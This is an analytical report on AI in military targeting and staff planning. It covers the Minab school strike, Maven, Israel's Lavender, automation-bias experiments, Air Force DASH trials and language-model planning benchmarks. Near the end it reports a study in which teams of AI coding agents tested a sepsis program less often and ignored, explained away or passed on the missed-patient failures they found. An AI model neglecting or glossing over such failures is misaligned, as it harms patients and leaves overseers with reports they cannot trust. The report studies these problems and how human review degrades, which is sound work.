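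Both comparisons could be right if CSIS means the number of targets a staff can develop in a day and Kane and Chaudhry mean the number a force can strike. A force with a long list of prepared targets and enough missiles can strike many of them on the first day without AI. Maven's speed matters more once that list runs short, as it eventually did. By July, Cooper had told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios sources cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

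### The school in Minab

The worst known mistake of the campaign came on its first day, the morning of 28 February, when a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had been in American records for years. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were already phoning parents to collect their children. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, has identified 157 of the dead, AP reported. Of these, 123 were children, all aged 13 or younger. Airwars puts the full toll between 157 and 168, and some other counts are higher.

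The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong. A video verified by The New York Times (2026) shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. Officials told the newspaper in March that a preliminary military inquiry had also found the United States responsible. The administration has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said it was "possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake was the cause.

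The school building had once been part of the base. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off. They also took down watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still had the building coded as military when it passed the data to Central Command. Officers there used the data to set the coordinates for the strike.

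The rest of the account comes mainly from anonymous officials. An American analyst had apparently noticed by 2019 that the site looked like a school, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Staff looked at the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. Senators described these press reports in a July letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) and demanded the full investigation.

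The failure resembles the earlier example of the clinic that an agent recorded as a barracks, except that here people had made the record and left it uncorrected. Even a database corrected in 2019 could have been wrong again three years later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post investigation, reported that walls put up in 2022 separated another building, now a medical clinic, from the rest of the compound.

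CNN reported in July, citing three sources, that senior commanders had also received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

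If those sources are right, time pressure contributed to the deaths in Minab even though the target was an old one. The pressure came from a start date that the United States and Israel had chosen themselves. They had a military reason to hit many targets at once, because ships and commanders scatter after the first explosion. That reason doesn't apply to a building, which would still have been there the next day. A fresh look at a satellite image might have shown the sports field.

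### What part did AI play?

Accounts of AI's role have changed since March. Investigators considered early on whether an AI model or another data program had caused the mistake, but officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and described the mistake as a human error common in wartime. The newspaper compared it to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when the CIA relied on old maps and military planners assumed the CIA had checked the site. That strike killed three people and involved no AI.

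In September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators blamed AI in part. The findings included outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, and reliance on Maven, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). A Chinese account of the same reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

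The March and September accounts are compatible. Software can contribute to a mistake without making it if people stop checking something because they believe the software is checking it. Palantir's reply reads as a denial of blame, but it also supports this explanation. If Central Command's staff left the check to Maven, and Palantir never considered it part of Maven's function, nobody was doing it.

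CNN's account is harder to reconcile with the rest. The warnings about old intelligence appeared inside the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). So some software, whether or not it was Maven, flagged the problem, and commanders overrode it. Perhaps the warnings covered so many targets that they didn't show which one was a school. The full investigation should be able to settle this.

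No public evidence shows whether Claude or any other language model handled the Minab target. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. The mistake could have happened without a language model, because the record was already wrong before Anthropic was founded.

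AI might even have prevented the strike. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the Pentagon's targeting database is years overdue for replacement by an automated system. Some targeting experts hope for an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. Such a check takes few resources and could have been run on every building on the list before the war, when there was enough time.

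The Pentagon still hadn't published its findings by 26 November, O'Connor wrote that day. Members of Congress said the investigator submitted a report in April, and Cooper said on 19 May that the inquiry was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

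### Twenty people instead of two thousand

In the 18th Airborne Corps exercises, about 20 people with Maven matched a 2003 cell of more than 2,000. These exercises are more relevant to tempo pressure than the first day in Iran because the 2003 cell handled time-critical targets, which appear during the fighting.

The comparison also allows a rough estimate of how much human analysis each target gets. If the 2003 cell's 2,000 people spent 3 percent of their time on analysis, as Cukor's figure suggests, they did the work of 60 full-time analysts. Even if the 20 people using Maven did nothing but analysis, they would spend only a third as much time on each target, given the same number of targets.

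Cukor wasn't describing that cell specifically, and a third of the time may be plenty if the data are better organised. But on these figures Maven would reduce people's thinking time as well as their drudgery, while its supporters tend to suggest it would reduce only the drudgery. We can't tell from the exercises whether the lost time mattered, because nobody dies when a reviewer misses something in an exercise.

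### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The most direct testimony about short reviews comes from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. The officers discussed Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

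The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts and said its rules required analysts to check independently that each target met the relevant definitions under international law.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the officers described what they did, while much of the military's reply concerned what its rules required. Even if the rules require an independent check, an officer may spend only 20 seconds on it, making the approval nominal. But the officers were anonymous, and the military has not released records showing how long reviews usually took.

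Lack of time doesn't fully explain the short reviews either. One officer described handling dozens of targets a day, but at 20 seconds each, 60 targets take 20 minutes and leave most of a shift for closer checks. According to the officers, the army had examined a sample of Lavender's results early in the war, found about 90 percent correct, and then allowed wide use of its lists. After that, longer reviews may have seemed pointless. The US Army in Europe wants its own software to agree with analysts 90 to 95 percent of the time, and once it reaches that rate, commanders there could also decide that longer reviews are pointless.

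The officers described Lavender as a machine-learning system that scored people using surveillance data. A related system, Gospel, recommended buildings as targets. Neither was a staff agent, meaning a language model that works through a multi-step task with software tools. Their use is still evidence of how officers treat a long list of machine recommendations, and a staff agent could produce a similar list with a persuasive written justification for every name.

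### When does approval amount to control?

At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned members of the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing, announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), included witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and two other institutions.

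Steven Feldstein of Carnegie, one of the witnesses and a former State Department official, later explained the argument to O'Connor. He said operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence and confirm that a target is military, so mistakes will happen. Software also combines so much of the intelligence that a single design flaw can have outsized effects. The second problem would remain even if reviewers had plenty of time, because they would still be looking at what the software had put together.

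Feldstein gave no figure for the window, and no listed witness represented Central Command. The hearing therefore added an argument about human control but little evidence about what reviewers did in the Iran campaign.

In Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an Army officer who works with AI, disputes part of the argument. He says it is a misunderstanding that people approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review, because analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide. He considers the Minab strike a failure of intelligence and says people had checked the target against satellite images. He wrote this in June, a month before CNN reported that commanders had bypassed the warnings.

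Fecteau nevertheless shares the witnesses' main worry, that reviewers may increasingly confirm a model's reasoning instead of challenging it. Both sides accept that people approved the strikes, but they disagree about how much those people checked. The Pentagon could narrow the disagreement by publishing how long reviews took and how many targets reviewers rejected.

Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on autonomy and AI at the Center for Naval Analyses and has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, thinks the debate focuses too much on the moment of approval. Lewis told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it copies the way staffs already work. Lewis sees the biggest risk as nobody checking the result afterwards, because then a force can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

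That later check was incomplete after Minab. The military normally assesses a noteworthy strike in three stages, and had finished the first two within a week, according to Cohen. The third, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace it, but another source said the two could have run at the same time. Meanwhile, Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from their interviews, so commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could not use that information to avoid the same mistake.

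## Do people keep checking when the pace rises?

A record of approvals can show that an officer signed off on every strike, but not how carefully the officer checked. Researchers can measure the checking in experiments, because they know the right answer and can count how often people accept a wrong one. They can also change the time available while keeping everything else the same, which no commander will do in a war.

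### How a review turns into a formality

An officer who reviews target packages at night might have 14 minutes for each. That is enough time to read the agent's summary, open the latest satellite image, read two of the reports behind the summary and phone an analyst about anything odd. With three minutes, the officer would still read the summary but skip the reports and the phone call, because each means opening another program or waiting for a person. The rules would be the same and the officer's name would still go on the form, but the officer would have almost nothing to check the agent's summary against.

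Earlier research is consistent with this. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, summarises studies finding that people short of time work faster, concentrate on what seems most important and skip the rest.

A language model makes it easier to skip checks because its summary reads like finished analysis. A yellow box on an image clearly needs someone to interpret it, whereas three paragraphs and a recommendation look as if someone already has. The summary is just as fluent when it rests on a single two-year-old report as when ten reports agree. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) suggests, as a possible explanation of what users did, that a single fluent, authoritative answer can reduce scrutiny even among cautious users. It adds that quick acceptance may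 instead be how people manage limited time.

A run of correct answers has a similar effect. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 2 percent of packages, an officer who reviews 50 per shift will have no serious mistakes to find in about one shift in three. After a few such shifts, careful checking starts to feel like a waste of effort. An officer who checks less also finds fewer mistakes, which looks like evidence that the agent has improved. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Officers may therefore review a more accurate agent less carefully, although the total number of mistakes could still fall.

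The idea that officers approve quickly because they fear blame for delay has less support. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome was the same. This suggests that an officer in doubt would rather wait. A headquarters' record-keeping could reverse that incentive, because the morning report lists a delay beside one person's name, while a wrong target may take months to discover and involve a dozen people. None of the experiments below tested whether fear of blame for delay is stronger than fear of blame for a harmful action.

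### Complacency and competing tasks

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) is the classic review of this research. Complacency means watching a machine too little because it usually works. Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the monitoring for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

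A watch officer with a telephone, a map and four chat windows fits that description. A faster pace could therefore weaken checking even if the officer still has as much time for each item, because the other work gets busier too.

Quiet hours may also do harm. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that people's capacity for attention shrinks when they have little to do. If so, an officer who has spent four hours watching an empty queue may be badly prepared for a rush.

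In 2009, Boussemart and colleagues tested people under time pressure on a real staff task, matching Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions. Sixteen participants, mostly MIT students, had five minutes to build a strike plan by hand or with an automatic matching tool. The tool's plans always met the firm requirements, such as which warhead a mission needed, but were usually not the best available. In one scenario, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving participants 90 seconds to plan again.

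The odds of using the tool doubled in that scenario, though with so few participants the real increase could be anywhere from 16 percent to more than threefold. Scores did not change significantly. Some participants refused to use the tool because they expected to do better by hand. Several said afterwards that they should have used it, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The best score under pressure came from someone who let the tool build a new plan and then changed the assignment of two missiles. That participant relied heavily on the tool but still reviewed its work, so using automation more doesn't necessarily mean using less judgement.

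### Cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a far larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then saw advice from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

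People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while people who learn more come to see its limits. The last estimate rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. But if the pattern is right, an army that gives its whole staff a short course in AI may bring many of them to the level of knowledge at which people rely on it most.

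Changing an answer could be reasonable. Participants got only 53 percent right in the practice rounds, where guessing would have got about 50 percent right, so many had little reason to stick with their first answer.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for skill, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

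The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). The matched public group changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice at nearly the same rate, 44 percent for cadets and 45 percent for the public. These figures are probably too high. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four-ninths of those rounds came with AI advice, which should give about 524 rounds with advice in total. The reported count is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which cadets kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with.

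Rejecting good advice can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the *Vincennes* as an example. They write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as an airliner, but it had correctly shown only that the aircraft was climbing.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain why they resisted bad advice better than the public did. But the cadets were also much better at the task, with 77 percent right in practice compared with 52 percent for the public, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The statistical model adjusted for skill but could not adjust for the three-year gap. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove training made the difference. Neither experiment isolates the effect of pace, because all the participants were under time pressure and the harder rounds hid more of the aircraft and allowed less time.

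### When less time improves the result

Experiments that do vary the time available have had mixed results, partly because the aids differed in quality. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people searching for targets in a simulated drone task relied more on an automated aid when they had less time. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 finding by Rice and Keller that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it and did at least as well as the aid.

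Checking improves accuracy only if it removes more mistakes than it adds. Suppose an aid is right on 95 of 100 items. A reviewer who corrects three of the five mistakes but wrongly overrules ten of the correct answers reduces the number of correct answers to 88.

Accuracy is a poor guide for a targeting cell, though, because it counts rejecting a correct item the same as missing a mistake. If the ten wrongly rejected items are lawful targets that the staff can look at again tomorrow, and the three caught mistakes are schools, most commanders would want to keep the reviewer. In supply work, it may be better to let the agent act without one, since a wrongly rejected order could leave a battery without shells.

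Other researchers found no benefit from time pressure. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect luggage X-rays. Less time never improved overall performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, asked participants to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They used the advice less accurately with 12 seconds than with 25.

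Experts also sometimes defer to wrong AI advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with advice from an image-analysis AI. Half the images came with a time limit. The AI improved the specialists' results overall, but in about 7 percent of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct assessment. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger, because the specialists moved closer to the AI's figure, but it did not make them more frequent.

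A headquarters that counted only how often officers accepted bad advice would have missed that change. In estimates of civilian deaths, the size of the errors matters at least as much as their number.

### A language model and a ten-minute deadline

The aids in those experiments gave short answers such as a label, a number or a match. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used a language model and a task much closer to staff work. In the study, 393 American adults played a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused, in exchange for an end to lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay justifying their decision.

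Some participants had 10 minutes and others had 30. In a pilot study with no time limit, people had taken about 20 minutes. Participants could use a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of their time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements about whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for errors and made-up information.

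When participants had ten minutes, those who had the chatbot early averaged 3.80 and those who had it throughout averaged 3.49, compared with 2.75 for those without it. With 30 minutes, the pattern tended to reverse, and people who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Participants rated their own critical thinking about the same in every group, so they apparently didn't notice the difference.

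This is good news about staff agents for an officer who must write an assessment in a hurry, but it is less encouraging for one who must check an agent's work. A reviewer who hasn't absorbed the sources can't easily see what a summary has left out. Zhi and colleagues did not directly test how often people catch a bad assistant's errors. The chatbot in their trials never misrepresented a document, so they measured how well people think with a good assistant. None of these experiments combined serving officers, a language model and a deadline.

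### What helped people check?

Having people commit to an answer before they see the machine's is a promising method. When Rieger and Manzey showed the advice before people inspected an X-ray, time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid. When the advice came after the inspection, time pressure harmed only those working without an aid.

Zhi and colleagues' results limit how far a headquarters could rely on staff forming a view before they see the AI's answer. With only ten minutes, participants who started alone and got the chatbot near the end did worse than those who had it from the start. A person can form a view of an X-ray in a few seconds, but not of seven conflicting documents in six or seven minutes. An analyst could reasonably look at an image before the software shows its label, but an officer with three minutes for a target package probably couldn't form an independent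 view first and would need a longer review.

Better explanations also help only partly. Tatasciore and Loft found that participants used advice more accurately when the interface was more transparent about the automation, but this did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline. Agent Network's tool for tracing claims to their sources may have the same limitation.

The pathologists with longer careers relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. But those who felt most confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence in an AI-assisted decision is weak evidence of a careful check. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, and recommends consistent design so that users don't misread an upgraded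 system.

Some military proposals have not yet had such a test. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, published a scenario in which a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. It proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, the model's confidence, the model's identity and the origin of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each one aloud. It also suggests a second approver for riskier strikes and a script of five legal questions, which would give the lawyer six seconds for each. The last question is what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds, which is useful only if someone is willing to wait for the answer.

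### From a short test to a twelve-hour shift

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish their survey, while a watch officer's shift lasts 12 hours. The officer also knows the job, can ask a colleague and may be held responsible for a death. For those reasons, the public's results probably exaggerate how readily an officer would accept bad advice.

By contrast, other differences suggest that officers would catch fewer mistakes than the participants did. Horowitz and Kahn's adviser was wrong about half the time, and participants were told whether they had been right only during practice. They never saw the long run of good answers that makes an officer relax, and a mistake in one package out of 50 is easier to miss than a mistake in every other package. Fatigue could increase or reduce checking, because tired people sometimes check their main task more carefully and neglect secondary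 ones.

The experiments moderately support the claim that people rely more on an aid when time is short, though not in every task. They don't justify any particular estimate of how often an officer would approve a bad target package.

An exercise could measure whether officers keep checking when the pace rises. Forty serving officers would each work twelve-hour shifts with a real staff agent, reviewing 50 packages in a slow shift and 250 in a fast one, which allows 14.4 and 2.9 minutes per package. The organisers would plant serious mistakes in 2 percent of the packages, or one in a slow shift and five in a fast one. Ten slow shifts and two fast ones per officer would yield 400 planted mistakes at each speed, probably enough to detect a fall in the share caught from 70 percent to 60. A second group would review the same packages without the agent's summary, to separate the effect of the pace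 from the effect of the summary's prose. The organisers would also need to record how many good packages the officers rejected.

The results would supply the chance that a review prevents a serious mistake, which was missing from the earlier comparison between the harm of delay and the harm of a mistake. If 2 percent of packages contain a serious mistake and officers catch 70 percent of those mistakes, that chance is 1.4 percent, and a review is worth the delay when the mistake would be at least 71 times as harmful as the delay. If officers catch only 20 percent at the faster pace, the mistake would have to be at least 250 times as harmful. A review would still clearly be worth the delay if the mistake could lead to the bombing of a school, but it might not be if the mistake would only misdirect a lorry.

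## Are the agents reliable enough to be left to act?

The earlier examples assumed that an agent makes a serious mistake in 2 percent of target packages, but the real rate affects how long people stay involved. At 20 percent, a reviewer who catches 70 percent of the mistakes finds one in about one of every seven packages, and no sensible commander would remove that reviewer. At 0.2 percent, the same reviewer finds a mistake in about one of every 700 packages, or about one every 14 shifts at 50 packages a shift, and a commander may decide to use the reviewer elsewhere.

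A more reliable agent may still do as much harm as a less reliable one, because headquarters give good agents more work. An agent that handles 50 packages a day with a 20 percent error rate gets ten wrong, as does one that handles 5,000 a day with a 0.2 percent error rate.

### Two students against fourteen

The US Army's Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers, compared how a staff of 14 students and two students using agents did mission analysis. In this planning step, a staff works out what its orders require, what it knows about the enemy and what could go wrong. Thad Weist, an instructor at the college, and Skyler Kepley, a student there, describe the test in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

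The 14 students worked mostly by hand for about five hours, or about 70 person-hours in total. The pair spent one hour setting up agents on Palantir's Vantage platform and another producing the brief, or four person-hours in total. One agent covered the whole order, another covered the enemy and the terrain, and a third combined their work. A fourth wrote the slides from the others' output without seeing the original documents.

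The agents' brief scored 60 percent "equivalence" to the human one. Without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could describe but not draw, it scored 90 percent. Weist and Kepley attribute other omissions, such as risk assessments, to gaps in the instructions.

These percentages are hard to interpret. A score of 100 percent meant an exact match with the students' products, so an agent would lose marks for improving on the students' work and gain them for repeating their mistakes. Weist and Kepley thought the agents wrote clearer mission statements than the students did. They don't say who did the scoring, and there was only one team on each side. The agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which was about a year old when the article came out.

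In a longer exercise, 61 students played the staff of the 25th Infantry Division for two weeks, with an agent that drew on the same documents they did. The account in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes AI as a "powerful cognitive partner" when properly resourced, which is a judgement about its usefulness more than its accuracy.

### Mistakes that people caught, and one they nearly didn't

The three captains who planned a brigade exercise with AI tools show more clearly what the mistakes look like. Their staff, from the 101st Airborne Division, produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. A plans officer talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes, and half an hour later a tool had turned the transcript into a draft order.

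According to the captains' Modern War Institute article, the tools named the wrong units and got travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. They also reversed phase lines, which units use to coordinate their movements, and invented control measures that weren't in the original order. The captains warn that any of these errors could have led troops to fire on their own side. Section chiefs caught the errors because they refused to treat the output as already checked. The captains judged the results themselves, without a comparison staff or a count of errors, and they could report only the mistakes that somebody had noticed.

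In a Pacific wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, a team asked Scale AI's Donovan system, running GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan ignored resource limits, and the players took half an hour to notice. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that the team nearly lost the game by relying on the plan.

Wilcox and Metcalf also argue that such models can't think of possibilities without precedent. In another exercise, students responded to a Chinese cyber-attack, and the model never suggested that they consider Taiwan. But the students hadn't thought of Taiwan either, so this is weak evidence that humans have an ability the models lack. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and newer models are far more capable than GPT-4o.

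### Ten plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has tried to measure the quality of machine-made plans in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). After the first trial, in 2025, the Air Force said AI tools had made a command staff's decisions seven times faster, Breaking Defense reported.

In the second trial, people and AI tools planned how to strike a set of targets with particular aircraft and weapons. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in about eight seconds. But some of the tools' plans wouldn't have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Companies had only two weeks to build the tools. The War Zone's *Air Force AI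 Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted the general's caution with an enthusiastic official press release from a few days earlier.

The Department of War said that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. At 70 percent, three of every ten recommendations are invalid, and an officer would need much longer than eight seconds to identify them.

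Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that in the third trial 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of people's plans. People took about 19 minutes, while the AI systems took less than a minute. The Air Force judged the plans itself, but it has not explained who graded them, what the standard required or whether the graders knew which plans came from a machine.

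The comparison also put the human operators at an unusual disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the trial, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the problems were deliberately outside the operators' normal training. They had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, and one junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative documents so that its software could read them. In a war, someone would have to do that under the same time pressure, or the agent would have to work from messier data.

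The simulation didn't fully include weather either, and staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making the kind of mistake Claude described after the second trial. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing such plans is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute.

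More trials followed in 2026. DefenseScoop reported on a combined DASH wargame in May, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a later one that brought Air Force and Space Force battle management together. In July the Army tried out COA-GPT, a tool it hopes will cut planning from days or hours to seconds (U.S. Army, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*).

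### What newer models leave out

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on mission analysis. Three of the four researchers work for Scale AI. Planning experts made up ten crises, each with ten to twelve documents. Twenty models wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, which were graded against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements that the experts had written in advance.

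The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the main group of models, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements when a document stated the answer, but only 33 percent when the model had to infer it. Six in ten failures were omissions. For example, one document named seven partner governments, but a brief by Claude Opus 5 mentioned only "willing regional partners". A reviewer checking for false statements wouldn't catch that omission. The briefs also contained three to five outright errors each, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

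A language model graded the briefs against the requirements without seeing the documents. To check its grades, four qualified planners graded a sample of 190 items. They split evenly on 26, and the model agreed with the majority on 78 percent of the rest.

No people wrote briefs for comparison, because a planning team would need a week or more to write one. A real staff in a hurry might leave out just as much. The word limit caused some of the omissions, since scores rose when the researchers removed it. The college's test compared agents with people but had no independent standard for judging either.

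### Small errors and late answers

An agent doing a whole job can go wrong at any step. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody corrects the mistakes, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. A six-step job with a 98 percent chance of success at each step has an 89 percent chance of succeeding overall, and a twenty-step job at 99 percent per step has an 82 percent chance.

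| Reliability of each step | 6 steps | 13 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 51% | 36% |
| 98% | 89% | 77% | 67% |
| 99% | 94% | 88% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

The best tool in the third DASH trial was 97 percent reliable. If each of the 13 steps in the Air Force's planning framework were that reliable, only about two-thirds of plans would be free of mistakes.

Real errors aren't independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. An agent may later notice that something doesn't fit and correct it. Errors may also cluster in difficult cases. More jobs are then flawless than the formula predicts, but a flawed one may contain several mistakes that support each other. An agent that mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher may go on to interpret the car behind it as an escort and propose a weapon suited to launchers, and the finished package would look consistent.

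If each of six steps is done correctly 98 percent of the time, the whole task is done correctly about 89 percent of the time. When people hand the work to each other and catch half of the mistakes after each step, that rises to 94 percent. An agent that runs all six steps removes those handovers, and a single approval at the end has to replace them.

Staff errors are also harder to notice than a missed interception. When a ship's gun misses a missile, the crew knows within seconds, and nobody disputes what the gun should have done. A staff may not learn for days, if ever, that its agent misread a radar signal. By then the operation may have gone badly for several other reasons too. Many staff products have no correct answer on file, and experts may disagree about what it would be, as the four planners did.

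Proving that an agent is reliable therefore takes a lot of work. To be 95 percent confident that it makes serious mistakes in fewer than one package in 1,000, testers would need to check about 3,000 packages in a row without finding one. If an expert took 30 minutes to establish the right answer for each package, that would take 1,500 hours. The testers would have to repeat much of this work whenever the headquarters changed models, as the Pentagon has been doing in 2026.

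A commander may feel convinced much sooner. But after 300 good packages in a row, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, which would mean 50 serious mistakes a day in a headquarters that handles 5,000 packages daily.

### When agents work in teams

Many staff agents will work together, as the Pentagon plans for Agent Network. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that behave well alone also behave well in a group.

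In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In some runs a single agent did everything, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

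With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and five or less for the remaining two. Teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap.

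In a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. So a headquarters can't assume that a team will do well on the next job because it did well on the last one.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, give it the power to change any part of that system, and give all the agents the safety requirements in writing.

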